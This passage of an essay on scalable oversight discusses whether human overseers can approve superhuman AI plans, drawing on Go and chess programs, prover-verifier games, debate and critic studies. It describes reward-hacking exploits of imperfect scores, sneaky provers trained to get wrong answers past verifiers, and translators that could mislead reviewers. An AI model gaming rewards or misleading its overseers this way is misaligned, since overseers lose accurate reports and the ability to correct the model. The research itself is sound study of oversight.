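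Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had described a related problem in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). He calls an agent uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. In the strong form, the agent knows facts that people don't, and uses them in strategies that people wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. His example is an 11th-century household that wants to cool its home. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner.

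The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses the same term for being unable to predict an AI's behaviour precisely and consistently. That condition is much weaker and matters less for approving plans. A chess novice can't predict a grandmaster's next move but may see at once why it was good.

Both arguments leave an overseer able to approve more good strategies than they seem to. The limit that Silver and Sutton describe depends on what she can appreciate, which may be far more than she could think of. Even if she underrates a strategy, it is rejected only when she underrates it by enough to change the choice. The household in Yudkowsky's example sees only a sketch, with no explanation or working machine. A demonstration would convince them in a minute, while an explanation would take longer because they would first have to learn that a gas heats up when squeezed and cools when it expands.

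### Move 37

Board games offer the clearest cases of strategies that experts failed to appreciate. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in four games out of five.

On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo left a group of its stones on the lower half of the board and played beneath a lone white stone elsewhere. One commentator called the move very strange, and another thought it was a mistake. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes Cade Metz's report in Wired that the commentators "couldn't even begin to evaluate the merits of the move". Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

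Opinion soon changed. Fan Hui, the European champion, said he had never seen a human play such a move, but he found it beautiful. He had lost five games to AlphaGo, so he was more used to its play than the commentators were. Three years later, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reported that KataGo, a newer Go program, would have exchanged one other pair of moves first and then played the same move.

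If AlphaGo had needed the commentators' approval for the move, they would probably have refused, but that might not have made AlphaGo much less likely to win. The 1-in-10,000 figure measures how rarely people would think of the move, not how much better it was than the next-best one. AlphaGo also won three other games in the match, so it might have won this one with a more ordinary move.

Experts could also work out for themselves some of the reasons behind AlphaGo's play. DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, a commentary on the games, describes how the Chinese professional Nie Weiping examined an opening from the fifth game. He imagined removing four white stones and the four corresponding black ones, which left a simpler position to judge, and concluded that AlphaGo had correctly evaluated the result as favouring White.

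### Starting without human games

The version of AlphaGo that played Move 37 first learned by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. DeepMind's 2017 paper *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* gives the following Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

| Version | Started from human games? | Elo rating |
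|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee, which played Lee Sedol | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | 5,185 |

The fairest comparison is between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used much the same learning method. Zero won 89 of their 100 games, close to the 87% expected from their ratings. Master also used some hand-written descriptions of the board, so its training on human games may not explain the whole gap.

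This supports the worry that human examples can hold a program back, but only modestly. Master started from human games and still won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It was able to exceed human level because it went on to learn from wins and losses. It also didn't need anyone to approve its moves. If it had, and training had rewarded only the moves that professionals liked, Master might well have hit the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe.

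A 2026 match gives a rough idea of how much the best human Go player still misses. Lantz recounts in *go lives* that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the other two. If Shin had to approve KataGo's moves, he would presumably accept at least those he would play himself, so the restricted program should be able to play about as well as he does. The exclusion loss, the part of the loss caused by ruling out plans the overseer won't accept, would then be at most about two stones.

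Three games are very little evidence, and Shin has had years to study the moves of programs like KataGo. Two stones is a small handicap, but without it KataGo would probably win nearly every game. An organisation that only needs good work might hardly notice a loss of this size, but one that has to beat a rival that has no overseers might lose every time.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

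If experts can learn a machine's ideas, they may reject a strategy today but accept it next month. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without human games.

The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the line of play it chose from inferior lines it had considered. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and kept those that passed two tests:

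1. The concept had to be teachable. An early version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the relevant moves, practised on positions that illustrated the concept. It then had to improve on positions it hadn't seen.
2. The concept had to be new. The patterns found in AlphaZero's own games had to account for it better than the patterns found in grandmasters' games.

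Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
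| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. With these results and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3, even if the concepts are independent. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence.

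No grandmasters practised on ordinary puzzles for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and call the study a proof of concept. They did run such a comparison with an early version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from positions chosen to illustrate a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster chose a natural developing move, a bishop to the central square e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then moved it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose with the pawn on its original square. The grandmaster solved none of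 the four puzzles on this concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

That explanation takes a paragraph, and most chess players could follow it. The grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's move themselves, which is harder than approving a plan that shows the move, the expected replies and perhaps the reason for the detour. The scores after studying may therefore understate how many of these plans a grandmaster would accept. The players praised the ideas after seeing them, calling some "clever" and "very interesting", but they knew that the solutions came from a much stronger player. A fairer test would show them AlphaZero's move and a weaker one without saying which was which.

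In other ways, the study makes human overseers look better than they are. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Many of those were probably already known to chess players or useful in only one position, but some may have been valuable ideas that are hard to teach. The grandmasters were also in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. A junior engineer approving an agent's billing migration is unlikely to be as close to the agent in skill as the grandmasters were to the chess AI.

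### When a high score may be a mistake

Go and chess may be misleading examples for a more basic reason, because their rules settle exactly who has won. If a program keeps winning with moves nobody understands, people can still tell that the moves are good. Silver and Sutton themselves note that earlier reinforcement learning succeeded on closed problems with precisely defined rewards but did not carry over to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined.

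If the reward is imperfect, a baffling plan that scores very high may be brilliant, or it may exploit an error in the scoring. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is brilliant, one in 1,000 exploits an error, and both kinds baffle the overseer and get top marks. Only one in eleven of the baffling, top-scoring plans is then brilliant, so accepting them all would be worthwhile only if a brilliant plan gained more than ten times as much as an exploit lost. If only one plan in 100,000 exploited an error, ten in eleven of these plans would be brilliant, and a rule against baffling plans would lose a lot of value.

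Searching harder for high-scoring plans can make an agent more likely to choose an exploit. The task limits how high an honest plan can score, but an exploit may have no such limit, as with the blocked camera in Camera Dropbox. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring plan would choose an exploit whenever it found one.

When an overseer insists on plans she can follow, some of the strategies she gives up are harmful, so losing them isn't a real loss. MONA, for example, rules out harmful strategies as well as excellent ones. A study that compared recorded scores with and without her rule would count every rejected exploit as lost performance.

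Silver and Sutton propose using feedback from users to correct faulty rewards. A user could name a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would turn it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would then report how satisfied she was, and the network would adjust the reward. They expect this to correct many misaligned rewards by trial and error, though they don't promise perfect alignment. The method should work well when people notice the harm quickly and can undo it, but it would help less with the billing agent's rounding error, which might go unnoticed for months.

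Even in Go, an exact final result doesn't mean every strange move was good. In its fifth game against Lee, AlphaGo made an early move that looked like a mistake. After the game, Demis Hassabis, who ran the company that built AlphaGo, left open whether the move was a mistake or a creative new idea (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*).

Some strange moves are just blunders. In *Adversarial policies in Go*, an opponent trained to exploit a strong Go program led it into losing positions. The program missed saving moves that a person with a few months' experience might have found, and it estimated its chance of winning at 91% only 25 moves before it lost a group of stones. An overseer who deferred to the program's confidence would have approved those moves.

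### Checking the answer instead of the route

In some work, nobody needs to understand the strategy because a computer can check what it produces. The best example is mathematical proof, where a checking program accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules.

DeepMind's AlphaProof learned in this way. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it proved theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. By 2026, AI systems were producing computer-checked proofs far beyond competition level.

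A mathematician who had to approve AlphaProof's approaches in advance might have rejected many that succeeded. No one had to approve them because a bad approach fails the proof check, and even a thousand failed attempts use computing time but harm no one.

But somebody must still read the theorem's statement, which is usually far shorter than its proof, and judge whether it is the right thing to prove. In Lean, a widely used formal language, dividing by zero gives zero, so a carelessly written statement can be easy to prove for a reason its author never intended. The proof would then pass the check but establish the wrong thing.

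Other tasks allow this to differing degrees, depending on whether people can say exactly what they want, check it cheaply and survive the failures.

| Task | What a check of the result can settle | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether the theorem follows from the rules | Whether the formal statement means what they intended |
| Delivery timetable | Whether it meets every stated limit, and its cost | Whether someone forgot a limit |
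| Billing migration | Whether the new code reproduces past invoices | Rare cases missing from past data, and whether staff can maintain the code |
| New drug | Whether patients in a trial improved | Whether it is safe enough to give to anyone in the first place |
| Ten-year company strategy | Very little until years later | Nearly everything |

An overseer can let the executor use any strategy for a proof or a timetable, because she can check the result before anyone uses it. With a drug or a company strategy, the attempt can do harm before there is a result to check, so a plan nobody understands is much harder to justify. The billing migration is between these cases. The engineer could run the old and new code on copies of past data, approve an odd approach if the invoices match, and review only what the comparison doesn't cover.

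### How many strategies are out of reach

If an overseer accepts only plans she can follow, whether she loses the best strategies depends on how hard it is to make those strategies understandable to her.

| Strategy | What the overseer needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legible as stated | The plan alone | Keeping a local copy of answers because a service limits requests |
| Legible after explanation | Reasons, examples or some teaching | AlphaZero's bishop detour |
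| Not legible at any affordable cost | More than the strategy is worth | A forced win in a chess ending that takes hundreds of moves, with no simple idea behind it |

Explaining a plan to the engineer is worthwhile if the plan's advantage over the best one she can already follow outweighs the effort of explaining it. If an unusual migration plan would save 40 hours of work, it makes sense for her to spend ten hours learning why it works, but not six months. If her company had a hundred similar migrations ahead of it, the six months could be worthwhile. Teaching is therefore most useful when an idea comes up repeatedly, as a good chess concept does over a career.

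People seem able to understand much of what a superhuman chess program knows without being taught it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that much of what AlphaZero had learned corresponded strongly to human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues also counted the independent patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity when it processed its own games and when it processed grandmasters' games. Its own games produced about 5% and 3% more patterns in the two layers where they expected new concepts. These percentages give only a crude estimate of how many new concepts there are, and they don't measure how useful those concepts are. Even on puzzles selected for new ideas, the grandmasters found a quarter of the solutions before any teaching.

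The teaching study also gives the best available evidence on strategies that need an explanation. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts after studying only a few examples of each. Silver and Sutton point out that AlphaZero's new strategies changed how people play chess and Go, so many people managed to learn them. Before they get an explanation, though, experts may well reject such plans, as grant reviewers seem to reject very novel proposals.

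There is no comparable estimate for strategies that nobody could explain with reasonable effort. The five concepts on which players didn't improve might have needed only more practice. More importantly, Schut and colleagues set aside the machine's power of calculation, which is probably the source of most inexplicable strategies. If the only evidence that a move is best is that a program has checked millions of continuations, there may be no shorter explanation to give.

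Counting the strategies that an overseer can't follow wouldn't show how much she loses, because she loses a lot if there are only a few but they include the best ones. The result of the earlier calculation with 1,000 candidate plans depended on whether better plans tend to be harder to follow, and the chess and Go results don't show whether they do.

A Go tournament could directly measure how much strength a program loses when a professional must approve its moves. The program would play an unrestricted copy of itself, but the professional could veto any move it proposed and ask for another. In some games, the professional would see only the proposed move. In others, the professional would also see the program's expected continuation, or would have spent a month studying its style beforehand. If the restricted program won nearly half its games once the professional could see the continuations,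 explanation would be enough to recover almost all the lost strength. If it still lost most games after the month of study, the lost strength would come from moves that even a trained professional couldn't accept on their merits.

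## What it costs to make strong work checkable by weaker reviewers

Training a model to give correct answers can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways within one answer, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible.

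They then trained for clarity with a prover-verifier game, in which a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a much weaker model (the verifier) scores how likely each one is to be correct. The game descends from interactive proofs, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as a powerful prover making a claim while a weaker verifier questions it before deciding whether to accept.

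### How the game works

Each round has the same steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers and solutions that the prover wrote in earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning in two roles, which its instructions assign at random. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.
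3. They add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data. The next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

In the version that worked best, a solution earned −1 if the verifier scored it below the average for its problem, whether or not it was correct. A solution scored above the average earned its score if it suited the prover's role and the negative of its score if it didn't.

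The sneaky prover gives the verifier practice at finding subtle mistakes. In one late example, two housemates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon covers 400. The sneaky solution is orderly, but it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the housemates buy four gallons instead of three.

The game is designed to produce two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts all its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, the players reach a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold, though real models only approximate these properties.

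### The legibility tax

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports about 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. The prover therefore gave about a quarter fewer correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, a term they credit to Jan Leike.

In return, people could check the helpful prover's work. The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained only for correctness. On the helpful prover's solutions, they improved from round to round and ended up doing as well as they had on the starting model's, even though the prover now solved many more problems.

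This is encouraging, because nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. But the contractors could presumably have solved most of these problems themselves with more time. The junior engineer in charge of the billing migration lacks knowledge as well as time, so a tidier layout may help her less. The test also left out about a third of the problems, those for which a prover's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

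The size of the verifier mattered too. The game worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, the prover's solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings.

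### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected they had overestimated the tax. Their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so pressure to write clearly may have interfered with its reasoning. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without having to write clearly, and training another to turn the result into a readable justification.

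Kim and Lee first trained a solver for correctness alone and then froze it. A separate translator learned to rewrite the solver's work, without changing its answer, so that a small verifier would accept it. A sneaky translator was given the correct answer and argued for a different one. Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness so that the verifier must accept correct solutions but the prover doesn't have to solve every problem. This lets a model count as checkable even if it sometimes gets things wrong.

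The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and the solver and translator together got 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. The paper's version of the original game, with a single prover, got 22.3%.

The match between 57.0% and 56.9% is less impressive than it looks, because the translator is given the solver's final answer and told to end with it, so accuracy could hardly fall. Kim and Lee did not test on people whether the translations are easier to check, which matters more than the accuracy match.

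One of their samples gives some reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver computes 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the honest translator gives the 42 and the 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same two steps and answers 126. The honest translation is shorter than before, but it omits the addition, the one step that would show a reader which answer is right.

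A faithful translator also has to justify the solver's answer when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. In those cases, as Kim and Lee note in their proof, both translators are trying to get the verifier to accept an incorrect answer, so only the verifier's soundness protects the reader.

The 22.3% may overstate how much a single prover has to lose. The models were small and old (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as solver and translator, and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion as verifier), and the single-prover version differed from the original in several details. Kim and Lee also point out that their single prover could not reason before it began its proof, and that this could be another main cause of the tax.

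A more recent experiment fits that explanation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve harder maths problems. The model could reason privately before writing the solution that a weaker judge would see. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% when it was rewarded only on the judge's verdicts, and at 77.3% when it was rewarded on the true answers. The experiment didn't measure legibility, but having to convince a weaker judge lowered this model's peak accuracy by less than five percentage points.

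### What a translator cannot fix

A translator can remove the loss that occurs when a reviewer rejects good work because it is badly explained. It can't help if she would reject the strategy even after a good explanation. In the billing migration, a clear explanation of the preparation step won't get it approved if the engineer still thinks it takes too long.

In the earlier calculation with 1,000 candidate plans, the engineer loses 0.73 standard deviations of quality if she can follow only a random 100 of the plans as the agent writes them and excludes the rest. Suppose good translations raise the number she would accept to 400. The best of 400 plans is on average 2.97 standard deviations above the mean, so her loss falls to 0.27. To recover the remaining 0.27, she would have to change her mind about the other 600 plans. Translation helps much less if the best strategies are mostly among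 those 600.

Tests on school maths can't show this second kind of loss, because every problem has a short solution that nearly any adult would accept. They therefore provide little evidence about unfamiliar strategies, or about strategies that no practical explanation could make clear to a weaker reviewer.

A translator rewarded for winning approval could learn to leave out whatever the engineer dislikes, and a more able translator could be more misleading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges heard from a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. When the advisers were stronger, the judges agreed with them more often and were less accurate.

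### When there is no answer yet

All these games check finished solutions to problems with known answers. A plan for the billing migration has no known answer, and its quality is a matter of degree. Completeness and soundness would need to be restated in terms of V, the average result the executor gets from a plan. Completeness would mean that the overseer accepts the executor's plans when their V is above some minimum standard, and soundness would mean that she rejects every plan below it, however persuasive the explanation.

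Training a verifier to do this requires plans whose V is already known, so it again depends on outcome feedback unless the verifier's judgement carries over from tasks with quick results. Kirchner and colleagues suggest relying on such transfer where true answers are scarce, but they couldn't test it because they used only one set of problems.

Checking that a translation of a plan is faithful is also harder than comparing two final answers, which a program can do instantly. Two versions of a plan may look equivalent but lead the executor to do different things, so a developer would have to run both to be sure.

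Finally, both the overseer and the executor read the plan, and a version that suits the overseer might be worse for the executor. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, the study of agents that use websites, provides some evidence on this because it varied the format of the plans. The planner wrote a numbered list of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode (a rough imitation of a computer program) or a prose narrative. The study used 158 tasks that five models had failed in all 25 attempts without a plan, and each agent tried every task five times.

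The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of tasks the agent solved at least once in five attempts. The second is the percentage of all attempts that succeeded, calculated from the study's figures.

| Planner → executor | Subgoals | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini → GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1 / 2.1 | 4.4 / 1.5 | 4.4 / 1.5 | 5.1 / 3.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL → GPT-4.1-mini | 5.4 / 1.7 | 4.2 / 1.7 | 5.4 / 1.7 | 6.6 / 4.0 |
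| Gemini 2.5 Flash → GPT-4.1-mini | 7.0 / 3.2 | 3.2 / 1.2 | 4.4 / 2.2 | 5.7 / 3.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL → Qwen-2.5-VL | 2.5 / 2.1 | 5.1 / 3.8 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 3.8 / 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini → Qwen-2.5-VL | 5.1 / 1.8 | 7.5 / 2.3 | 5.0 / 2.3 | 5.1 / 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Qwen-2.5-VL | 3.2 / 1.0 | 5.7 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 1.5 | 4.4 / 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7 / 3.0 | 7.6 / 4.4 | 8.2 / 3.5 | 7.6 / 5.5 |
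| GPT-4.1-mini → Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7 / 5.0 | 8.9 / 3.9 | 7.0 / 3.7 | 9.5 / 4.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL → Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9 / 4.5 | 7.0 / 4.1 | 4.4 / 3.4 | 8.9 / 4.5 |
| Average | 6.0 / 2.7 | 6.0 / 2.8 | 5.1 / 2.5 | 6.3 / 3.5 |

The study highlights the pair in which Gemini 2.5 Flash both planned and executed. This pair solved 8.2% of the tasks at least once with pseudocode plans, more than with any other format. The designers of the pseudocode format did not intend it for human readers, so the result might suggest that agents do better with plans that people find harder to read.

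The full comparison doesn't support that. The 8.2% is 13 tasks, one more than the checklist or the narrative solved. Even for this pair, narrative plans succeeded on 5.5% of attempts and pseudocode on 3.5%. Across all nine pairs, narrative had the best averages on both measures and pseudocode the worst. Success was so rare that most of these differences could be chance, but there is no sign here that a readable format makes the executor perform worse. The study didn't ask people to judge the plans, so it can't show which format would be easiest to approve.

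### Critics and debates

Another model could leave the plan as it is and help the overseer judge it. In a debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In a critique, one model looks for faults in another's work.

Debate seems to help little when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how success in four oversight games depends on the models' general ability, using Elo ratings. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger model would win about ten comparisons in eleven, the paper estimated that debate gives the right result 51.7% of the time. That is higher than the 9% to 14% success rates in the other games, such as finding a hidden flaw in code, but a judge guessing at random would be right in half of all debates.

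The strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart, so the estimate for a 400-point gap comes from extending fitted lines beyond the data. More encouragingly, the same lines show that judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly did, so a more capable debater was not noticeably better at misleading the judge. The models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may be more persuasive.

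A single critique may be enough under some conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judgements in three of five pairings, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and where the judge also checked its claims. In one of the two failures, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, when it mostly summarised the arguments instead. An engineer who reads an AI critic's comments instead of the plan could make the same mistake.

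People may benefit from debate more than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technical developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing one adviser argue for one answer didn't help (accuracy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after). The starting accuracy in the debate group was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, and the final accuracy was still not far above guessing.

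Another approach is to have the strong models settle their disagreement instead of arguing to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that weak judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. But much of the gain comes from trusting the models, because the judge nearly always accepts their answer when they agree. The method assumes they are honest, and if they agree on a mistake, the judge will probably approve it.

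Critics can also improve training. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to the Gemini experiment, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. The critic needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length.

None of these experiments had a weaker reviewer approve plans and then measured the results. Elasky and colleagues name long-horizon planning as an eventual aim but didn't test it. *From Intent to Execution* (2026) does use critiques to revise plans, repeating the process until each plan passes a set of quality checks or reaches a limit on attempts. It reports that this made the plans' overall structure more accurate, but its critic improves the plans rather than helping a weaker overseer decide whether to approve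 them.

An AI critic may also favor AI-written plans. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human experts and four AI reviewers scored 32 one-page research plans without being told who had written them. The human experts rated the AI-written plans about as highly as the human ones, while all four AI reviewers scored them roughly a point higher. There were no results to check the scores against, so nobody knows which reviewers were right.

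For the billing migration, a critic would be most useful for finding omissions, such as how the old code rounds half a cent, which the engineer could check in a few minutes. It would help less with the hours of preparation she wants to cut, because she would still have to predict how much time that preparation would save.
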